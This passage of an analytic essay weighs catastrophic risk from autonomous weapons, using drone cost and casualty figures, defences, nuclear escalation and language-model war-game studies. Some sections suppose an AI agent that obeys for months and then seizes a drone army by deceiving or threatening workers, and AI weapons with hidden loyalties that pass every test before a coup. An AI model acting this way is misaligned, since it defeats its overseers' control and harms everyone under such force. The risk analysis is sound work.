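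Aguirre answers that nuclear weapons also cost billions to develop, whereas drones would be far cheaper and would keep improving. That is a good reason for a country without nuclear weapons to want drones, but a poor one for a country that already has thousands of warheads.

Maas and colleagues also quote a 1969 United Nations study, which put the cost of civilian casualties at $2,000 with conventional weapons and $800 with nuclear ones, but they warn that these figures are out of date. American prices have risen roughly ninefold since then, so $800 would be about $7,000 today. Aguirre's drones look cheap beside that, although the study's figures are not really comparable with a price per death because it counted casualties per square kilometre attacked. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically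 so", and that some buyers might choose them anyway because the materials are easier to get.

Price comparisons of this kind matter only if somebody sets out to kill as many people as possible. If a hacker or an AI system seizes a fleet, or a faulty command launches one, the number of drones governments have already built for other reasons matters more.

### Production and delivery

Maas and colleagues thought in 2023 that production was a serious obstacle. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that buyers worldwide would purchase about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They also doubt that the insect-sized drones some writers imagine being used by the billion could do much more than reconnaissance.

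They also gave several replies to their own objection. A drone with a bigger weapon could kill dozens of people or more, although the supply of munitions would then become the limit. A government that expected to fight an equally powerful enemy might expand production enormously, and in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Mass production could also lower the price.

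The forecast now looks far too low. Ukraine's armed forces expected to receive 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, small drones that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). That is 1,500 times the number of attack drones that Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years. Janes was presumably thinking of larger and more expensive aircraft, although cheap drones do much of the killing.

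Delivery is still a problem, and Maas and colleagues say their figures do not begin to address it. Turchin calculates that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so 16.4 billion would weigh more than 1.6 million tonnes. Cargo ships could carry that much. Getting the drones from the ports to every village would be far harder, especially after the first attacks, when people would be watching for them.

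Maas and colleagues quote the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most major nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people, and it would take almost 60,000 attacks that deadly to kill everyone.

### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In the film *Slaughterbots*, terrorists use tiny drones to massacre students. Paul Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list of what would have to be true for its story to work. Governments would have to mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction and be unable to keep them from terrorists. The terrorists would have to be capable of large coordinated attacks, and nobody could have an effective defence. Scharre thought these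 assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all connected with the film, replied in 2018. According to Turchin's summary, they argued that countries may have good reasons to build large drone armies, that defending against small drones is hard, and that terrorists could obtain many of them. Russell also told Breaking Defense (2019) that colleagues who work on drones believed they could build such a weapon as a class project. That is a reason to think one drone would work, but it is little evidence that anyone could make and launch a million.

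Insurgents had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria (Turchin counts 31) when Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, conceded that he expected larger attacks with more autonomy. But he doubted that groups without state backing could mount attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. He thought the two sides largely agreed about what was technically possible. CNAS (2018) quotes him as saying that their differences had as much to do with "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology".

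Events since then have partly supported both sides. Governments now produce small lethal drones by the million, but they build them to fight soldiers, and human pilots fly most of them. In July 2026, Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, still treated terrorist attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction as a future danger. The sceptical commenter on Aguirre's essay had argued that building a fleet of hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones is a serious industrial project that no non-state group could manage. That still seems right for a group that builds its own drones, but less so for one supplied by a government.

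#### How well defences work

Defenders now have much more experience, with mixed results. CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025) describes three attacks on American bases in Iraq and Syria in October 2023. US forces stopped three of the five drones, but the other two injured people. CNAS concluded that no single weapon can defeat every drone and that even the US military will not shoot them all down. It recommended layers of different defences and judged high-power microwaves the best technology against swarms. It also found that the Pentagon was testing its counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic imitations of enemy drones, which gave false confidence.

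An article on War on the Rocks pointed out that defenders cannot afford to keep firing million-dollar missiles at thousand-dollar drones, but they can attack a whole swarm at once with jamming, microwaves or hacking.

Choussat (2026) reports that three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets, but expects drones to improve faster than defences. Autonomous drones are harder to jam, and small, low-flying drones are hard to tell from birds or trees on radar. Nets leave gaps, and buildings weaken the electromagnetic pulses that might otherwise disable drones throughout a city. These defences also have to be in place before the attack. A commenter on the forum version of Choussat's essay, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, took some comfort from the record of older weapons. Trucks and rifles have been available for decades, so people know roughly how often terrorists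 use them and how many people those attacks kill.

Even a fairly good defence makes little difference to the extinction calculation. If defences stop a share *d* of the drones, each death takes 1/(1 − *d*) drones. At 75 percent that is four drones per death, which would raise the cost of 8.2 billion deaths from Aguirre's $3.3 trillion to about $6.6 trillion. At 99 percent, each death would take 100 drones and the cost would be $164 trillion, more than a year and a half of the world's output. A defence that stopped most drones would therefore save a huge number of lives, but to make the attack unaffordable it would have to stop nearly all of them and protect nearly everyone.

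Russell once suggested that people might invent an electromagnetic weapon or send up their own cloud of drones. When Popular Science asked him in *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* whether anything would work against millions of drones, he replied, "I feel like we don't want to find out."

### What drones achieve in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a much better test of these prices than anyone had in 2018. Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025, and its crews killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers with them, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That is about 17 drones made for every casualty.

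Production has grown since. Ukraine's government aims to make more than 7 million drones in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*), and President Zelensky has claimed a capacity of 10 million a year (TechRadar, *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*). The defence ministry said drones had killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russians in 2026 by 19 November (h.ua, 2026, *Безпілотники України уразили понад 2 млн цілей у 2026 році*).

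It is harder to say how many of them died. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, reported hitting 801 soldiers on 8 November and killing 281 of them (Militarnyi, *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record*, 2026). Two days later they reported hitting 806 and killing 295 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine’s drone forces report record 806 Russian troops hit in one day*, 2026). By these counts, about 36 percent of the soldiers hit on each day died. But Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps estimated that it killed 6,753 Russians and wounded 3,316 in November (Rannou, *'One regiment a day'*, 2026). That means 67 percent of the casualties died, though the corps also uses weapons other than drones.

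The table shows what each share implies. The 2026 rows count production only up to 19 November.

| Drones counted | Drones per soldier killed or seriously wounded | Drones per death if 36% died | Drones per death if 67% died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all 4 million | 17 | 46 | 25 |
| 2025, 3 million FPV drones only | 13 | 35 | 19 |
| 2026, at 7 million a year | 19 | 54 | 29 |
| 2026, at 10 million a year | 28 | 77 | 41 |

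At 19 to 77 drones per death, killing 8.2 billion people would take about 160 billion to 630 billion drones. Ukraine, making 10 million a year, would need at least 15,000 years to produce that many.

The Unmanned Systems Forces' own accounts suggest a lower number. According to h.ua's *СБС виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій за три місяці* (2026), the forces put the average cost of hitting a Russian soldier between September and November 2026 at $1,050. If 36 percent of the soldiers hit died, each death cost about $2,900, seven times Aguirre's estimate. At that price, killing 8.2 billion people would cost $24 trillion, and more if the $1,050 leaves out pilots, training and the rest of the army that supports them.

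These accounts do not fit well with the table. Choussat gives $500 as a typical price for an attack drone, so $1,050 would pay for only two per casualty, not 17. Part of the gap is probably because the country's total output includes scouting drones, drones that attacked vehicles, and drones still in storage. Some bomber drones also return and fly again. Two drones per casualty is about six per death, which would reduce the number needed to kill everyone to roughly 50 billion. The evidence therefore supports a range from 50 billion to 630 billion, with no good reason to favour the middle.

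Aguirre's assumed success rate of 50% is closer to the data than the assumed price. The Unmanned Systems Forces flew 435,700 strike missions in those three months and claimed 188,145 targets hit, or about 43 for every 100 missions. Crews across the whole country confirmed about 820,000 strikes in 2025, one for every five drones made.

#### What the Ukrainian figures leave out

Soldiers are much harder to kill than most civilians. They dig in, spread out, carry jammers and expect to be attacked, so an attack on an unprepared city might need far fewer drones per death. But Ukraine's drones have skilled pilots and rely on scouts to find targets, and the average hit came only 3.55 kilometres from the front. A fleet sent to kill everyone would have to find people across the whole world.

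All these figures come from one side in the war. Crews submit video of their hits, and analysts check the claims in a military data system called DELTA. But the crews also earn 12 points for killing an infantryman and 8 for wounding one, which gives them a reason to overstate their hits. The rate can also change quickly. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports 13,468 soldiers hit in September and 20,002 in November. Weather may also affect the rate. Vivdych's *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (2026) reports that the daily count fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked under fog.

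If between 36 and 67 percent of the 320,000 casualties died, Ukraine's drones killed roughly 115,000 to 215,000 people in less than 11 months. At that pace they would kill a million people in four to eight years. Those deaths would not meet Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe, because they would all be in one region. But the judgement that swarms are unlikely to kill a million people in the near term seems less likely to be right than it did in 2023.

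Production could also grow much further. Ukraine's supply of FPV drones rose almost two and a half times between 2024 and 2025. OSW (2025), a commentary from a Warsaw think tank, describes an industry that lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion and took in over 44 billion in 2023. If annual output doubled every year from 10 million, it would pass 8.2 billion in ten years. The cost would probably stop this growth before there were hundreds of billions of drones. At $500 each, 50 billion drones would cost $25 trillion, a large part of the world's annual output, and 630 billion would cost more than three years of that output. Other governments would certainly notice even the smaller fleet being built.

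### Why the last survivors matter most

So far, every person has been counted as equally hard to kill. Suppose instead that the attack comes in waves, each killing the same share *f* of the people still alive. After *k* waves, 8.2 billion × (1 − *f*)ᵏ people are left. If each wave kills 90 percent, about 820 people are left after seven waves. If each kills half, it takes 23 waves to get below 1,000.

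The first of the seven waves kills 7.4 billion people, and the last kills 7,380. If every wave costs the same because the weapons have to search the same land each time, a death in the last wave costs a million times as much as a death in the first. If a death in the first wave costs $400, a death in the seventh costs $400 million.

Searching all that land is possible in principle. LOCAAS, the flying weapon that the Pentagon never fielded, could search 62 square miles, so about 930,000 weapons with the same reach could cover all the land on Earth once. But LOCAAS was designed to find missile launchers in the open, whereas people can hide under roofs and trees or below ground, and can move into areas already searched. If the 820 survivors were spread evenly, each would have an area about the size of Uruguay to hide in.

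The share killed would also fall from one wave to the next. The first wave would catch people in cities by surprise. By the third, anyone still alive would either have found good shelter or live somewhere the drones rarely reach. If the first wave killed 90 percent of people, the second 80 percent of the survivors, the third 70 percent, and so on down to 10 percent in the ninth, about 3 million people would still be alive at the end, compared with eight people if every wave killed 90 percent.

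Turchin reckons that only a few thousand people would have really strong protection, and mentions nuclear submarines that can stay away from the surface for six months or more, and islands beyond the drones' range. Neither refuge is perfect, since submarines run out of food and a ship could carry drones to an island. However, the attackers have to find every refuge that could rebuild a population, and the survivors need only one that the attackers miss. (How small a group could recover is a separate question.)

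#### Who keeps the weapons running

An attack that succeeded at first would destroy its own supply chain. Drones need fuel or electricity, spare parts, repairs, and factories to build replacements. If each wave killed 90 percent of the people still alive, 82 million would be left after the second wave and 8 million after the third. These survivors would include few of the miners, refinery workers and chip makers that the fleet depends on, and even fewer who were willing to work.

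The owner could get around this by stockpiling enough drones for every wave before launching the first. But the stockpile would have to be enormous, and it would deteriorate while the search went on.

The alternative is an economy that runs without people, in which robots mine the materials, run the power stations and build the drones. Turchin discusses automated factories that could partly copy themselves, mainly as a way to make drones cheaper. They would matter more for keeping a fleet supplied after the workers were dead. If such factories existed, the supply argument would be much weaker. But whoever or whatever controlled them would already have a great deal of power, and the drones might be only a small part of the danger.

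### The worst wars and genocides

History gives some idea of how large a share of a population organised killers can kill. The Second World War, the deadliest war in history, killed about 3 percent of the world's population. Paraguay may have lost more than half of its population in the war of 1864 to 1870, though some historians' estimates are far lower. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodians in less than four years.

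Genocides have killed larger shares of the groups they targeted. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about 6 million Jews, roughly two-thirds of Europe's Jews, including about 90 percent of Poland's. Estimates for Rwanda vary, but a common one is that the 1994 genocide killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi in around 100 days.

Killing 90 percent in each wave would mean repeating what happened to Poland's Jews seven times in a row, on a global scale, with the survivors better hidden each time. If each wave matched the share of Jews killed in Europe as a whole, it would take 15 waves. The perpetrators in Europe and Rwanda also controlled the territory, held records of who belonged to the targeted group, and had neighbours to tell them where people were hiding. A drone fleet would lack these advantages in most of the world.

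These genocides ended when an opposing army defeated the perpetrators. A fleet attacking everyone would fight every army at once, which should make it easier to defeat. But if it won, the survivors would have no safe country to flee to and nobody outside to rescue them.

#### When killing no longer needs soldiers

Aguirre argues that with guns, tanks and aircraft, the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. With an autonomous fleet, one person could order a massacre with very little support, and would not need people willing to kill or risk their own lives. Drones have already removed much of that risk. The Unmanned Systems Forces reported losing 82 of their own people in three months, while hitting more than 50,000 Russians. But they still needed people to fly more than 700,000 missions, and autonomy would remove most of that work too.

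Soldiers' consciences have protected people less in the past than one might think. The organisers of genocide in Europe and Rwanda found enough willing killers, largely by turning one group against another. Someone who wanted to kill every human being could not recruit that way, because the recruits and their children would also be marked for death. Refusal is therefore a much stronger barrier to extinction than it has been to genocide, and replacing soldiers with machines removes more protection in the case of extinction.

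Some of it would remain, because the fleet would still need people to build, transport and maintain it. Most of them would not need to know what the fleet was for, and an army's ordinary preparations for war would be a convincing cover. The workers could stop once the killing started, but by then the drones for the first wave would already be in place.

Few owners would have reason to give such an order, since it would kill them too. Aguirre is more worried about selective killing, because drones that can pick out people by ethnic group, language or clothing would make mass murder easier to justify to those who order it. A fleet of these drones could carry out a genocide faster than any army and with hardly any accomplices. But if the software worked as its owners intended, the fleet would spare everyone outside the targeted group.

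## How autonomous weapons could contribute to a larger catastrophe

Autonomous weapons could help cause a catastrophe without killing many people themselves, for example if a few hundred drones started a nuclear war. Ruhl (2022) argues in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* that much of the danger comes from the weapons' effect on the chance of great-power conflict and nuclear war. Maas and colleagues also think AI has far more potential to cause a global catastrophe through its effects on nuclear forces than through drone swarms alone.

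An indirect route to extinction doesn't require billions of drones, but every step in it has to happen, so a single unlikely step makes the whole route unlikely.

### From a clash of machines to nuclear war

Suppose two rival navies keep armed, uncrewed boats near each other. One boat's software mistakes a rival boat's turn for an attack and fires. The rival boat fires back within a second, and others nearby join in. After the first mistake, every boat may be following its rules correctly. By the time an officer understands what happened, dozens of boats have sunk, and each government's records seem to show that the other side attacked first.

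Engineers could test for this kind of spiral if they knew how the enemy's machines would react, but armies keep that secret. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre points out that commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. Armies will therefore be tempted to let their weapons improvise and to make them react faster, and none will want to be the only one whose weapons pause.

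Autonomous weapons might also make governments more willing to start wars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines means fewer casualties for the attacking country, which makes an offensive war less politically damaging for its government.

#### What a small rise in risk would cost

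Aguirre estimates the expected number of extra deaths from a slightly higher chance of nuclear war as *p* × *r* × *D*, where *p* is the existing chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, *r* is the relative increase in that chance, and *D* is the number of people the war would kill in the first year. Aguirre takes *p* to be between 0.5 and 20 percent and *D* to be between 1 and 7 billion, and supposes that *r* is 10 percent. A 5 percent chance of war, for example, would become 5.5 percent.

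The lowest figures give 0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion, or 500,000 expected deaths. The highest give 0.2 × 0.1 × 7 billion, or 140 million. (Aguirre's essay says 150 million.)

Aguirre compares this with the number of soldiers' lives that the machines might save, and estimates that number at tens of thousands at most. That now looks too low, since Ukraine's drones alone have probably killed more than 100,000 Russians this year. But the comparison still holds with a higher estimate. Even if automation saved 200,000 soldiers, a 0.02 percentage point rise in the chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people would cancel the benefit.

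Aguirre doesn't derive the 10 percent. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war 10 percent less likely, the same calculation would give 500,000 to 140 million lives saved. The calculation is a good reason to care about small changes in the risk of nuclear war, but it doesn't show whether these weapons raise or lower that risk.

#### The case that the weapons do little harm

Kyle Bogosian, the sceptic whom Turchin cites, made a much longer case in *On AI weapons*, written under the forum name kbog (2019). Bogosian concludes that autonomous weapons are more likely to do good than harm, but that neutrality would also be reasonable.

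If half of the people killed in an ordinary war are civilians, fully automating both armies would halve the deaths, so wars would have to become more than twice as common for total deaths to rise. If three-quarters are civilians, wars would have to become more than a third more common. Bogosian thinks both increases are unlikely, because governments go to war for reasons such as security and the survival of the regime, which soldiers' deaths only partly affect. A commenter replying to Aguirre under *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* also doubts that more precise weapons make people much more willing to fight.

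This calculation leaves out the rare war that turns nuclear. If automation saved 100,000 lives in every conventional war, it would take 10,000 such wars to make up for one nuclear war that killed a billion people.

Bogosian concedes that faster and more brittle machines could make violence spread more quickly. But a government can accept compensation for a destroyed machine much more easily than for dead soldiers, so a battle between machines may end without a war. Fast reactions might also deter a surprise attack.

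There is some evidence that losing a machine is less likely to cause escalation than losing people. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. But Iran may have been more willing to fire because the aircraft had no crew. The argument also fails if an autonomous weapon's first mistake is to sink a crewed ship.

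#### Six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely

Maas and colleagues describe six scenarios in which military AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons:

1. An AI system authorises a launch or draws up the list of targets.
2. AI speeds up a war so much that leaders rush a nuclear decision. They might also rush because they overestimate what the enemy's AI can do.
3. AI causes a failure in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid or the computers that supply intelligence.
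4. AI-generated disinformation misleads leaders during a crisis. A third country might spread it to provoke a war between two others.
5. Hackers use AI to attack nuclear command systems. An attack on conventional forces could look the same if they share equipment with nuclear forces.
6. AI helps a country to find its rival's hidden nuclear weapons, for example with cheap underwater drones that track submarines. The rival might then use its weapons before it loses them.

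Autonomous vehicles play a direct part only in the sixth scenario, and they might not be armed. A drone only watching a submarine could still make the submarine's owner fear an imminent attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave most of these risks in place.

The first scenario has a partial precedent in Perimeter, a Soviet system that officers could switch on during a crisis. It would launch Soviet missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Few governments seem to want anything like this today. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader who keeps that promise might still rely on an AI system's advice.

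#### War games played by language models

Armies have started to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in planning and operations. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a Pentagon memo from January 2026 that calls for AI agents to do everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. CIGI also cites press reports that American forces relied on the language model Claude for operations in Iran.

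In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident rule replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent wasn't told it was an accident.

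In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a model that seems cautious in one test may be reckless in another.

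But Payne's game had fictional countries and artificial victory conditions, and in one scenario a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that uses nuclear weapons to win a game might not recommend them to a real president.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked for a single decision. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with real countries as the decision-makers, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose to use them less than 2 percent of the time. Threats and use combined averaged 31 percent when the models were advising North Korea and 10 percent when they were advising the United States.

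Repetition accounts for part of the gap between the two studies. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 percent of games would include at least one such attack. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models, the pressure to win, and opponents that kept escalating.

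The models in the larger study were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked a model only once would not see this inconsistency. The study had no human comparison group, so it's unclear whether experts would threaten nuclear war more or less often than the models did.

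Some of this behaviour may be easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) used one small model to play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Making the model's answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. But the countries still became more aggressive as the game went on, and the study did not measure whether restraint helped or hurt a country's other goals. A commander who feared losing might leave the instruction out.

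In all three studies, the models chose from a list of options and controlled no real weapons. The results are a good reason to distrust a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis, but they provide little evidence about how two drone fleets would react to each other.

The least likely step from a drone battle to nuclear war is a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Machines might start the fighting in seconds, but leaders would often have hours or days to decide how to respond. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with drones in May 2025 and agreed to a ceasefire within days. Russia has fought a huge drone war for years without using nuclear weapons. People controlled most of those drones, though, and neither case involved a large autonomous attack on nuclear forces. Such an attack would worry leaders much more, because they could lose the ability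 to retaliate if they waited.

### An AI that takes over a robotic army

Turchin argued that an AI could use existing robot armies instead of building its own, so a less capable AI could do the same damage. It would mainly have to gain control of the software that gives the robots orders.

If a government has put an AI agent in charge of coordinating its drones, the agent already has access to the plans, communications and weapons, so it might not need to hack anything. It could follow its instructions for months and then stop obeying.

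Bogosian objects that a very advanced AI would have many other ways to gain power, such as manipulating people or building its own robots, so keeping existing weapons out of its reach would hardly matter. Bogosian also objects that a weapon that reasons as well as the soldier it replaced should treat strange orders as suspect, and thinks that remote-controlled drones are probably easier to hack than autonomous ones because they depend on incoming commands.

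The objection about other routes to power seems right for an AI that far exceeds human abilities. A robotic army matters most to a less capable AI that could seize it but couldn't defeat humanity without it. We don't know how long AI systems will stay in that range, if they enter it at all. The objection about weapons that question their orders doesn't apply to today's small drones, which recognise targets but don't evaluate orders. And if every weapon ran the same advanced model, a deception that worked on one might work on all of them.

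#### The people behind the machines

A captured army would still need human workers to supply and maintain it. Global Security Review notes that support staff behind the front lines are now high-value targets, and that machines have not yet removed this vulnerability. Robots are a long way from doing all of this work. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a video of a humanlike robot, made by the San Francisco company Foundation, that "moves gingerly" as it loads a mortar.

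Single-use weapons also run out. If an AI captured a million attack drones and used about 19,000 a day, the rate at which Ukraine plans to make drones this year, they would last 52 days. Reusable robots would last longer but need more repairs.

The AI could pay or threaten the workers, or hide that it was giving the orders. That might work for a while, but once people found out, they could cut off electricity, sabotage factories and refuse to deliver parts. Keeping the army running through this resistance looks like the hardest part of a takeover today.

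An AI that depended on human workers would also have a reason to keep many of them alive. So a takeover that happened before the economy could run without people would be more likely to begin with subjugation than with extinction. The AI would no longer have that reason once it could replace the workers.

### A coup with soldiers who cannot refuse

A small group of people could also use a robotic army to seize power. This would be easier in one respect than an AI takeover, because a president or general may already lawfully command the weapons.

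Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to take part or at least stay out of the way. Rulers also need soldiers who will obey them when crowds protest. Bogosian cites the uprisings that began in Armenia and Sudan in 2018, which succeeded with help from soldiers who broke with the government. In 2019 the police and the army pushed Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, to resign. War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that authoritarian governments want autonomous forces partly because human soldiers might turn on them.

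A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each person in a plot independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, a plot of ten people stays secret about 90 percent of the time, and a plot of 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts. Real plotters choose people they trust and may tell most soldiers nothing until the last moment, so the true difference is probably smaller.

*Automating the Kill Chain* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worries that even democratic governments could turn autonomous weapons on their own people to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could openly demand AI systems loyal to them personally, insiders could secretly build in loyalty to themselves, or a few people could keep the most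 powerful AI for their own use. A secret loyalty would be especially hard to detect, since the weapons could pass every test and behave normally until the coup.

#### Why the off-switch does not help

Coup plotters who control the off-switch will not use it on their own forces, but they can use it to shut down units whose commanders stay loyal to the government. An off-switch that would be useful in an accident could therefore make a coup more likely to succeed.

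A second off-switch, held by a court or a parliament, would help if the plotters couldn't disable it. Bogosian suggests a different safeguard, a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to attack their own country's people. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, but only if the plotters couldn't change the software. Making the rule that hard to remove conflicts with the Pentagon's requirement that engineers can reprogram a misbehaving weapon quickly.

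#### When a coup becomes an existential catastrophe

A coup that killed few people could still be an existential catastrophe if it left almost everyone permanently unable to influence the future. Most dictatorships have eventually ended because the people rebelled, the army switched sides, the ruler died, or another country defeated them in a war. Obedient machines would make rebellion much harder and remove most of the danger of mutiny. If a single regime controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to defeat it. Billions of people might live under it for centuries, with no realistic way to replace it or correct its mistakes.

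The step from a coup in one country to permanent control of the world is the least convincing part of this argument. Other countries would have robotic armies too, and some would have nuclear weapons. The ruling group could split, and the ruler's death might start a fight over who commanded the machines. A regime that gave its AI more power to solve these problems might lose control to it.

Bogosian doubts that robots would make even one country's government very secure. Rebels could get AI too, and research on past wars suggests armies that rely heavily on vehicles do worse against insurgents, partly because they alienate the population. An air defence system can't guard a palace from a crowd, though the crew of an older gun could. These points are reasonable for the weapons of 2019, but less so for an army with millions of drones that can find individual people. Bogosian still sees a significant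 risk of severe autocracy, and thinks critics should worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

### Carrying other weapons of mass destruction

Autonomous vehicles could also deliver nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Each vehicle could then kill far more than one person, which would remove one of the main limits on drone swarms. There would also be no crew who might refuse to carry out the attack. Maas and colleagues think it is still unlikely that terrorists could cause a global catastrophe this way, but say that much depends on how potent the weapon is and that researchers have barely studied the question.

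For terrorists, the hardest step is getting a weapon for the drones to carry. Drones wouldn't help with that, and a group that already had the weapon could deliver it in other ways. Autonomy also adds least to the weapons that could kill the most people. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so better delivery vehicles would make little difference to how many people it eventually reached.

Governments that already have these weapons generally have missiles and aircraft to carry them. An autonomous vehicle would add to the danger mainly if it could get past defences that stop missiles and aircraft, or if its owner lost control of it. Russia is developing Poseidon, which Maas and colleagues describe as an autonomous nuclear-armed submarine drone. It would give Russia another way to destroy cities that its missiles can already reach.

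Maas and colleagues also consider attacks on infrastructure that large parts of the world rely on. In one example, drones disable a future project to cool the planet artificially, and temperatures rise again too fast for farming and ecosystems to adapt. The damage could be enormous, but an attacker might do the same with ordinary weapons, and it isn't clear that a million people would die.

Drones that sometimes carry nuclear weapons could be dangerous even when they aren't carrying any. A country that saw one approaching might have no way to tell what was on board. If its leaders assumed the drone was carrying a nuclear weapon, they might order a nuclear attack in response to a conventional one.

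## Comparison with other routes to extinction

Autonomous weapons kill people one or a few at a time, and somebody has to get each weapon to its target. Some other possible causes of extinction don't have to be delivered to each victim. A contagious disease spreads from person to person, and a greenhouse gas released in one country can warm the whole planet.

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American think-tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could use causes like these to kill everyone. The study lists what an attacker would need in order to leave no survivors. Most of the list also applies to a drone fleet, though autonomous weapons were not one of the study's cases.

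### Three ways to kill everyone

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too numerous, dispersed and adaptable. The researchers looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as success.

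One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis like that, but finding three scenarios unconvincing would not confirm it, because an AI might use a method the team hadn't considered.

The team found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. The nine nuclear-armed states have more than 12,000 warheads. If an AI launched all of them, each would have to kill about 680,000 people to kill everyone, nearly five times the death toll at Hiroshima. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

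The comparison with the asteroid is only partly reassuring, because less ash might still be enough to cause extinction. Researchers disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a research review, cites one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, largely through failed harvests. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Even under the worse estimate, about 3 billion people would survive.

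The team could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens. Its main doubt was whether an AI could infect people who isolate themselves, or kill them some other way. Natural diseases have done terrible damage without coming close to wiping out humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5 percent of the world's population, and that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The second figure matches the death rate in one of the waves of drone attacks imagined earlier, but those epidemics took more than a century.

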